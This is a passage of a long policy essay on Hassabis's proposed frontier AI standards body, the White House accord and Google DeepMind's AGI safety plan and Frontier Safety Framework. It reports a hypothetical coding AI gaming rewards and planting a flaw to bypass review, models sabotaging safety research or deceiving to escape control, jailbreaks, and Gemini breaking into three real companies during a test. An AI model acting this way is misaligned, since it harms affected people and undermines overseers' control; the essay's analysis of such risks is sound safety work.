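A more worrying difficulty is that the body would update the thresholds to keep up with progress. Suppose it sets them low enough in 2026 to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, then raises them in 2027 because the leading models have improved. A new model that only reaches the 2026 level would then be exempt, though it would be just as dangerous as a model covered in 2026. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months such abilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. The body could solve this by keeping fixed thresholds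 for the most dangerous abilities and raising only the others. His plan doesn't rule this out, but he doesn't mention it.

Companies might also try to stay just below the thresholds. Hassabis expects the opposite, because being a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. He may be right as long as a review delays a company by a month at most, but the label would be less attractive once failing the tests could keep a product out of the American market.

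### What FINRA does, and how far the comparison goes

Hassabis's model for the standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation, funded by the industry, that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can bar people from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, oversees FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

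Hassabis told *The Economist* that the AI body shouldn't be "just an industry body", but he also thinks an ordinary government agency couldn't move fast enough or get the right resources. His worry is fair, because people who can test a frontier model well could earn far more building one than government pay scales allow, and a law that listed the tests would be out of date within months. FINRA shows that a private organisation can be a strict regulator when membership is compulsory and a public agency supervises it.

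Hassabis has also tried to limit the industry's influence. In his essay, he calls for independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He told Axios that industry and government should also be represented, but that most members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. FINRA has a similar rule.

But FINRA can expel a firm without losing much income. If six laboratories funded the AI body equally, each would provide a sixth of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. The AI body would also have no equivalent of the SEC above it until Congress created an agency that could overrule it or gave an existing agency the job. The essay mentions federal oversight but names no such agency. Even two levels of oversight can fail, as when both the SEC and FINRA missed the fraud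 of Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor.

The AI body would also do different work from FINRA, which mostly checks whether brokers have followed rules that everybody understands. It would decide in advance whether a new product was safe to sell, which is more like approving a medicine or an aircraft. Amodei has called for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, the two men differ mainly on who should hold the authority. The difference matters most when a company disputes a result, because an agency with legal power can block the model, whereas a voluntary body has to persuade the company.

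### A first step towards a CERN, or a replacement for one?

The table compares the plan with the CERN for AGI that Hassabis had talked about for years.

| | CERN for AGI | Frontier AI Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | The world's best scientists, working together | Competing companies |
| Who decides | The project and its members, under rules Hassabis hasn't settled | Companies decide what to build; the body would eventually decide what they can release in the US |
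| Who is bound | Those who join, and everyone else only if states agree on a ban | At first only volunteers, later anyone deploying a frontier model in the US |
| What happens to the race | It ends among those who join | It continues, unless the body coordinates a slowdown |

The standards body would take up to 30 days with each model, far less than the delay Hassabis associated with the scientific route. In an interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, he guessed that route might take a decade or even two longer.

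Even those 30 days might not slow the race. Suppose every company releases a new model every three months. The reviews would delay every model by a month, but after the first delayed release, new models would still come out every three months, so progress would be as fast as before. Companies could also use the unreleased models themselves, including for AI research. The waiting period that Amodei wants would restrict such research, but Hassabis's review covers only a model's release.

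The power to slow development down is therefore the most important part of the plan for the race, but Hassabis gives it only half a sentence. He writes that the body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or how the body would check whether a company had slowed down. Still, one decision covering every laboratory would be better than separate promises to pause. The board's independent majority would be important here, since a company that was behind at the time would have a reason to vote against a slowdown.

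For this to work, the decision would have to be binding. A voluntary body could ask its members to slow down, but the laboratory that most wanted to continue could leave. Requiring models to pass a test before release wouldn't be enough either, since companies could still train whatever they liked.

Hassabis hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards, and he writes of "bringing the best minds together". But he never mentions CERN or a joint laboratory in the essay, and the shared standards would still apply to competitors.

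The body could still help a joint project get started. It would have an agreed measure of model capability, which such a project would need to decide when the last steps had begun. It would employ experts whom the companies trusted, and the companies would get used to handing over unreleased models. But a government may see less need for a joint laboratory if its standards body keeps certifying models as safe. On balance, the plan looks like a replacement for the CERN, chosen because it had a chance of happening in the time left. If the body worked well, it would make a CERN easier to build, but someone would still have to argue for one.

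### Why America would go first

Hassabis no longer wants to wait for an international agreement. He expects other countries to follow the American rules because they will want American technology and access to the American market, and he thinks China might eventually do the same. Altman made a similar proposal that month but called for an international effort from the start, coordinated by the United States. According to *The Economist*, both plans had been presented to world leaders at the G7 summit in June, and both would give the most advanced AI only to countries that joined.

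Hassabis's choice of an American body is understandable, since it was perhaps the only kind that Washington might accept. At the Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said that the Trump administration firmly opposed global AI governance. Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, also thinks Europe will have to follow the American lead on regulation, according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026).

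Access to the American market is a strong incentive for a foreign company that wants to sell there, but a much weaker one for a developer that publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese laboratories do. The body could bar American companies from offering such a model, but anybody could still download it. The body also could not slow training in China, so the American laboratories would have the same reason to hurry as before.

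Other countries would also have to trust the American government, which cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model in June without warning. A British or Korean official might reasonably ask whether the body would withhold approval for safety reasons or to put pressure on an ally. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former officials and policy experts, expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body with industry money set international standards. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start, whereas Hassabis would build the American body first and hope that other countries joined.

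On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten AI companies signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google's absence is a little awkward, because the promises overlap with what Hassabis had asked laboratories to do voluntarily. Google may have had a good reason, such as wanting to make only one set of commitments, in Washington.

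### How the federal part fell away

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled because it didn't win enough support within the administration. The fullest account, the Chinese-language *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

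On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

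The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and work out how the laboratories should carry out promises they had already made. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this, but some of the group doubted it had enough resources. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had explained how the Authority would enforce anything.

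The people under discussion to lead the body suggest that the companies wanted it to be credible. According to 李, they included Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, were possible scientific advisers. But the group hadn't yet contacted all of them, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

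The Authority would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments, although Meta could come under its standards later. This is a large gap, because in August Artificial Analysis' chief had ranked Meta's best released model above Google's. If the Authority tried to organise a slowdown, Meta would be free to continue while the others slowed down. Zuckerberg had just helped to defeat the order that could have bound them all.

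As of 4 December 2026, there was no reliable report that the Authority had opened, although a few news aggregators claimed that it had. Hassabis had told Axios in July that he wanted the body in operation "before year-end". The companies could still meet that deadline, but unlike the body he had described, theirs would have no federal overseer and no prospect of a compulsory test. He had acknowledged this kind of risk to *The Economist*, saying there were "obviously versions of this that could be not very useful."

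### The White House accord

In the meantime the administration had produced a scheme of its own. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the executive order. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains its four layers in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

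1. Each company adopts internal controls that monitor its models for risks such as hacking and biological threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole system.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies say only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when the models were far less dangerous.

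On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should have announced a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

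These dates make the accord more concrete than many voluntary promises, and an auditor who checks a company's controls all year may notice things that a 30-day review of a finished model would miss. But the accord has no test that every model must pass and no provision for slowing down. Hassabis wanted one organisation to judge every company by the same tests. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so Google's auditor and OpenAI's could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

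The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, which could eventually produce something closer to his plan. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust problems, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A purely private body is therefore poorly suited to organizing a slowdown, since only the government can give competitors legal protection to act together. Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make some of the same measures compulsory, including risk management and independent evaluation.

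### Who should write the tests, and who should pay

Self-regulation by AI companies drew plenty of criticism in September. Bill Gates said it wasn't enough, and Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, also criticised the idea. On 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the joint work on a standards body, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he didn't object to guardrails, only to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which supports his claim that he doesn't object to safety rules.

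The exemption for smaller models gives Hassabis a partial answer to Gomez. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* says it sidesteps the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back smaller rivals. The exemption spares small companies the cost of a review. But a start-up would lose it on becoming good enough to compete with Google, and would then have to pass tests that Google had helped to write. The held-out tests that Hassabis wants later would deal with this problem better, so it matters how soon they are introduced.

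The most detailed advice comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They accept that a body modelled on FINRA, reporting to the SEC, could be reasonable, and they don't want to delay it. Their main concern is money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the bonds they wanted to sell, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that turned out to be bad. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so agencies were tempted to rate generously. A single compulsory body would largely remove this temptation, because an AI company would have nowhere else to go. The temptation is greater under the accord, where companies choose their auditors, and the Authority could have the same problem if it only certifies auditors who then compete for business.

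Nguyen and colleagues would go further by dividing the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which runs widely used AI benchmarks. Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of secret defence work, could cooperate with a civil-liberties group. The companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This access should include models they use only internally, which would close the biggest gap in Hassabis's version.

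The body would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. A finding that a model can help build a weapon is itself dangerous, and spies will want to steal it. But if the intelligence agencies take charge of such findings, the public may never learn why a model passed or failed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want secrecy rules in place before the first secret result. The public would see a rating, the company would get confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of the most dangerous abilities.

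They also doubt that the tests are good enough yet to certify a model with much confidence. Most benchmarks measure commercially useful skills, and *The Economist* points out that testers rarely examine systematically whether a model will ignore instructions or pretend to be less capable than it is. Nguyen and colleagues would have the body certify a company's procedures and keep monitoring its models, since a test result for one version can soon be out of date. This fits the accord's continuous controls better than it fits Hassabis's single review before release, but the two approaches could easily be combined.

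All this would take longer to set up than what Hassabis wanted. He could object that a perfect regulator in 2029 would be useless if AGI arrived in 2028. *The Economist* quotes him as saying "Time is short, the hour is late". Still, some of their recommendations would take hardly any time. The companies could sign a contract for several years of access as quickly as one for a single model, and the board could reserve seats for allies before choosing who would fill them. Finding enough money from outside the industry would be much harder, and waiting for it might well delay the tests. A sensible compromise would be to start with the companies' money, collected as a fixed levy that they couldn't withhold, and gradually replace it with outside money.

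### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

Hassabis returned to the subject on 14 October, after his change of job, when he told a summit in Dublin that recent hacking by AI agents was an "early warning shot". He said the systems weren't yet powerful enough to cause worse incidents, but that the incidents could become major within the next couple of years. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he wanted the industry to learn from how biology and the nuclear sector secure critical systems. He also thought the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, which should certify systems in proportion to their risks and change as quickly as the technology did. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) stresses his call for a balance between regulation and opportunity.

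Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said more bluntly at the same event that new laws were urgently needed and that some people in the industry would have to get over their "allergy" to regulation.

That month Hassabis also told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) says he was arguing against writing rules before people understood the technology better, and finds this hard to reconcile with his warning in Dublin.

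The two remarks are compatible if Hassabis was thinking of detailed laws, since he could want strict testing and still fear what legislators might write. If a parliament wrote today's tests into law, companies could have to spend years on the wrong dangers, whereas a standards body could drop a bad test after three months. Bad rules can also make people believe that a problem has been solved.

But waiting for a better understanding is a strange policy for him. In his July essay he warned that advances at the frontier were outpacing people's understanding of the technology, and he blamed the race. If that is true, governments will fall further behind the longer they wait, at least until something slows the companies down. His remark also helps anyone who wants no rules at all, including people who helped to stop the executive order that would have created the body he proposes. And his plan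 needs at least one law, because only the government can make companies take the tests. That law could be very short, requiring frontier models to pass the tests and letting the body decide what they contain.

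## What the technical safety plan assumes about other developers

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but its developer then has to know how to make it safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's fullest account of how to do that. Its 30 authors include Shane Legg and Anca Dragan, who signed the employees' letter on pacing in 2026, and Lewis Ho, the lead author of the paper on international institutions. Hassabis is not an author.

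The plan addresses severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity. For smaller dangers, Shah and colleagues accept that a company can release its product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. With severe harm, the first accident could be a catastrophe, so developers have to prepare while they still have little evidence. Shah and colleagues also set a lower standard for AGI than Hassabis does. Their standard is a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It wouldn't have to discover general relativity, so the plan may have to work long before Hassabis would say that AGI had arrived.

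### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by what causes them, because different causes need different remedies.

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company rewards a coding AI whenever its changes go into the company's software. The AI learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code, and eventually plants a flaw that lets it install code without review.
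- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing that it will. An AI that runs a power grid might not know that a line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a blackout.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it. For example, people might hand over more and more political and economic decisions to AI until they had lost control, though nobody had chosen this.

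The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error very unlikely, and they expect it to work for AI too. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

Shah and colleagues assume that, at least until about 2030, AI will keep improving in the current way, through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. According to a study they cite, a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's should be technically possible by 2030. The plan therefore consists mostly of measures that fit into today's training methods. If a rival found a very different route to AGI, much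 of the plan would no longer apply. Shah and colleagues think this is unlikely, since nearly all the money and trained people are committed to the current methods.

The plan also assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the best humans. In chess, the top program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At his best, Carlsen could expect to score about 1 point in 100 games against that program. People can't reliably check work this far beyond them, so the plan relies on AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

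The paper describes the timing of such powerful AI as very uncertain, but says it could plausibly exist by 2030. It therefore proposes an "anytime" plan, made of measures that a company could put in place quickly whenever needed. The plan leaves out slower research, such as formal mathematical methods, though the paper says this work deserves funding. In 2022, Hassabis had hoped that researchers might stop near AGI and prove what a system could and couldn't do, but his laboratory's plan doesn't count on having time for that.

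The fourth assumption is that progress may speed up sharply once AI does the research. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a model from economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. The model says:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves, and *θ* is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*, then the effort is *c* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

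growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress becomes explosive. If it is below 1, growth slows down. For chess programs, researchers estimate the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the typical estimate is above 1, but the data are too poor to be sure. Shah and colleagues conclude that explosive progress is possible and that developers should prepare for it. They point out that the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and keeps the number of computers fixed, which makes it underestimate growth.

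The same equation helps show when a competitive lead could become decisive. Suppose two laboratories have equal computers and keep their discoveries secret, but one has slightly better software. The leader's proportional advantage grows if the ratio is above 1 and stays constant if it is exactly 1. If the ratio is below 1, the rival gradually catches up. So someone who thinks the ratio is 1.2 has much more reason to fear a small lead than someone who thinks it is 0.8. Leaks between laboratories would narrow the gap in either case.

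Finally, the authors assume that AI's general abilities won't make huge jumps without huge jumps in computing power or research effort. They searched for tasks on which a new model had gone from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct, and found only a few. In those cases, training had used about ten times as much computing power as it had for the previous model. If this pattern holds, developers can test their safety measures on today's model and learn something useful about the next one. They can also put off preparing for very advanced AI until they know more about it.

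Change could still be fast under this last assumption. If AI does the research, ten years of work might fit into one year, and safety research would have to speed up as much as everything else. The authors expect AI to do most of the safety research too. But a company under competitive pressure could easily use its new AI researchers to improve its products first, and the plan contains nothing to prevent this.

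### Keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them

The defence against misuse starts with finding out whether a model is dangerous. Researchers work out how an attacker might use it, then test whether it has the skills the attack would require. They can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with its help, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. If the model does badly even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, the developer can argue that it needs no special protection.

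Otherwise, the developer adds several layers of protection. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors how people use it, and gives the riskiest abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It guards the model's weights closely, because anyone who steals them can retrain the model to stop refusing. It can also use AI to find and repair security flaws in important systems. A separate team then tries to get past these protections, with extra advantages because a real attacker might put in more effort.

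Shah and colleagues don't trust any single layer of defense. They doubt that training a model to refuse requests will ever be enough to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get around this training, which people keep finding. Removing a dangerous ability from a model altogether would be better, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it.

### Training a model to behave, and watching it anyway

A model can become misaligned because its developer rewarded the wrong thing, as with the coding AI. It can also learn a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly in new situations. The first line of defence is to train the model better. For example, two copies of a model could criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other has a reason to point it out, and the judge can then reward the copy that is right. Researchers would also look for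 unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training.

As a second line of defence in case this fails, the developer treats the model like an employee it doesn't fully trust, limiting what the model can access and checking what it does.

If AI is going to do most safety research, the second line of defense, monitoring, can't replace the first, alignment. A well-aligned model would try its best to align its successor, but a misaligned model under close watch might do the work badly or sabotage it, and people would have trouble noticing. A company that reached this point with only monitoring working would have a strong reason to slow down, even if it could keep the current model from doing serious damage.

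Nobody knows how well either line of defense will work against much more capable systems. Shah and colleagues call their plan a roadmap rather than a solution. They acknowledge that misalignment might be easy to prevent with roughly today's methods, or impossible to prevent in systems far beyond human ability.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, criticise the wider approach that the plan belongs to. They agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably does what people want will also serve people with terrible aims. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the danger, they recommend models that are harder to subvert, external controls on those models and, above all, good governance.

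DeepMind's plan partly answers this concern by including defences against misuse. But Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intentions. If a developer, or a government that had taken over the developer, used an obedient AGI to seize power, that would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It also wouldn't fit the plan's other two categories, mistakes and structural risks, because somebody intended it. Shah and colleagues say the four categories aren't exhaustive, but this is a serious gap for anyone worried about the race. Musk feared that Hassabis would seize power this way, and rivals would fear the same of anyone with a decisive lead.

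### Why one careful developer isn't enough

Shah and colleagues say their plan won't protect the world from misuse if only Google follows it. An attacker who can't get help from Gemini can try another company's model.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each of which blocks a given attack 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker tries all five. If the models fail independently, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of getting past at least one. If Google alone raises its rate to 99 per cent, its model becomes ten times less likely to fail, but the attacker's chance only falls to 35 per cent. If all five companies reach 99 per cent, it falls to 5 per cent.

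Misalignment is a little different, because aligning Google's own model makes that model safer whatever OpenAI does. But it can't protect anyone from a competitor's misaligned model. The plan cites *Racing to the Precipice* among other work and warns that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not achieve much. It describes governance as "equally if not more important" than its technical work, and calls for developers to agree on standards so that competition doesn't drive safety down.

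The plan also considers the drawbacks of caution. According to the plan, a company could avoid every risk by never building AGI, but the world would then lose better medicine, education and science. Strong security can slow development, and strict monitoring sometimes blocks harmless requests. The developer therefore tests for dangerous abilities first and adds burdensome protections only when a model needs them.

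Competitors are also more likely to copy a safety measure that is easy to adopt, and publishing the plan let them do so without a treaty. They have less reason to copy measures that make a product worse. For instance, the plan suggests that developers could limit how freely a model searches for solutions, which would give it fewer chances to cheat but also make it less creative. Customers might well prefer a competitor's more creative model. The plan proposes measuring such trade-offs carefully, which helps a company choose but leaves it under pressure to put the product ahead of safety.

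### What the plan leaves out, and whether it needs a lead

The race to AGI fits the authors' definition of a structural risk, since no company can remove the danger by being careful alone. The paper's examples of structural risk include inequality, surveillance and a gradual loss of human control. But the authors discuss the race separately, as a governance problem, and leave it out of scope as well.

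Safety researchers can reasonably concentrate on what they can do while Hassabis talks to governments about the rest. But the race affects whether the researchers can succeed, because it influences how much time they have, how much of the company's computing power they get and how much delay its managers will tolerate. The plan lists what a careful developer should do without settling what happens if the work takes longer than the company will wait.

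Google can start on all of this without a lead or a joint project, because it can test, train and monitor its own models whatever its rivals do. The plan is meant to work at any time, so it would also suit a company in third place. A lead would still help, partly by giving Google more time for safety work. Also, while Gemini is the only model with some dangerous ability, attackers can't get that ability from another model, so Google's safeguards protect everyone until a rival catches up.

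However, the plan protects the world only if every developer near the frontier takes similar care. A standards body with real authority could require this without a shared laboratory. The case for a CERN for AGI gets stronger if alignment proves so slow or expensive that companies won't do it properly while competing. Common rules can therefore reasonably satisfy people who expect alignment to be fairly easy, but those who expect it to take many years have much more reason to want the competition to end.

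### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind implements the defence against misuse through a company policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version on 17 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. That version covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added measures against models that might deceive people to escape their control, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) said the company looked forward to working with other companies and governments and hoped for common standards. That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced version 3.0, which lists more dangers and sets out a more detailed way to assess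 them.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026. It is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm if nobody took precautions. For each, the framework recommends a level of security for the model's weights, based on a scale from RAND. Higher security levels are meant to stop stronger attackers.

| Critical capability | Security level |
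|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with similarly severe results | 2+ |
| Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
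| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, which call for lighter measures. A model reaches one of them if it understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Google tests a new frontier model before its first general release. An alert goes off slightly before the model reaches a critical level, to leave time to prepare. If the model reaches that level, Google develops safeguards and writes a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone at Google with the right authority must accept the safety case before release. For models that can speed up AI research, the same process applies to risky uses within Google. But Google can keep developing a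 model without these safeguards as long as it considers the weights secure enough. It could therefore keep training a model it thought too dangerous to release, as a company in a race would want to do.

### How Google's measures depend on its competitors

The framework makes the paper's point about other developers more strongly. Google DeepMind writes that certain protections would work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends security level 4 for AI that can automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This gives Google an explanation if it decides against paying for level 4 alone, though it doesn't say that Google won't protect its own model unless others do.

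Under the plan, Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a model that could help attackers is safe enough to release. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities".

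There is a good argument for this. If anyone can already download a model that helps with some kind of attack, making Gemini refuse mostly inconveniences honest users. But if every company reasons this way, standards fall to the level of the least careful one. One company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second releases its own because it adds little risk, and a third cites both to justify releasing its own. This can happen even if each company is right that its own contribution is small.

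The rule is also strictest for whoever is ahead, because the leader can't cite a rival's model with similar capabilities. For most of the summer of 2026, Google was behind several competitors, so in principle their safeguards could have affected how much protection it thought Gemini needed. By contrast, the framework doesn't list rivals' models among the things to consider when Google judges the risk of releasing a misaligned model. This is sensible, since a misaligned Gemini would be no less dangerous if Claude were misaligned too.

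Google DeepMind also assumes that other groups won't put much more effort than Google does into using a model for AI research, so it may judge a model partly by how much it speeds up Google's own work. In most tests, by contrast, it allows for outsiders who try harder than its own staff to get dangerous results out of a model. The assumption looks less safe after a year in which Google trailed its rivals in coding, because a rival that got hold of Gemini's weights might be able to do more with them than Google could.

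METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. That is encouraging, but a published policy does not guarantee "similar levels of protection", and outsiders can rarely check what a company does. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds and better security but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. It also calls the new governance section thin. That section is three sentences long and doesn't name any person or committee responsible for decisions.

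The disclosure rules are also cautious. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments. It may also consider telling other organisations. A competitor willing to slow down if everyone else did would want to hear about such a model promptly, but the framework doesn't guarantee this.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

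The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether Google had told the public enough. Google launched the model in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable yet, but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that in July 2023 Google and other companies had promised the White House to publish reports for all major new models more powerful than existing ones. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had also promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and on whether outsiders had helped test them.

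About three weeks after the launch, Google published a simplified six-page report. One governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a summary of Fortune's later coverage. Shah and colleagues published their call for common standards around the same time.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises, in an open letter to Hassabis organised by the campaign group PauseAI. According to TIME, they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race to release powerful AI if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. His statement appears on the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 parliamentarians. Google rejected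 the charge. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that a company spokesperson had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion of reneging was "inaccurate".

In the three weeks between the model's release and its safety report, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had finished testing before the release, and the short report left them with doubts afterwards. Google could fairly say that it did publish a report, and that a rule requiring one on launch day might make its staff rush the tests. A late report also doesn't prove that the tests were late. But cooperation is harder without timely reports, because they are one of the few ways for competitors to see whether Google is doing its share. If they suspect that it is cutting corners, they have more reason to do the same. Three weeks is also a long time in this industry, about as long as Google's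 lead with Gemini 4 Carbon lasted in the autumn of 2026.

### The test that reached three real companies

In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Irregular was testing how well Gemini could hack. It gave the model a fictional company to attack, in an environment that was supposed to be offline but was accidentally connected to the internet. The fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's system. It also searched the web for the name, found login details for two other companies in public online records, and used them to get into protected systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) report this.

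Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had believed the websites were part of the test. Google said the model stopped in each case before doing further damage. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, the company didn't consider this misalignment. That fits the definitions of Shah and colleagues, under which an AI that does harm because nobody told it about its real surroundings has made a mistake. But outsiders have to rely on Google's account of when the model realised the companies were real. If it carried on for a while after it had good evidence of this, the case would look more like misalignment.

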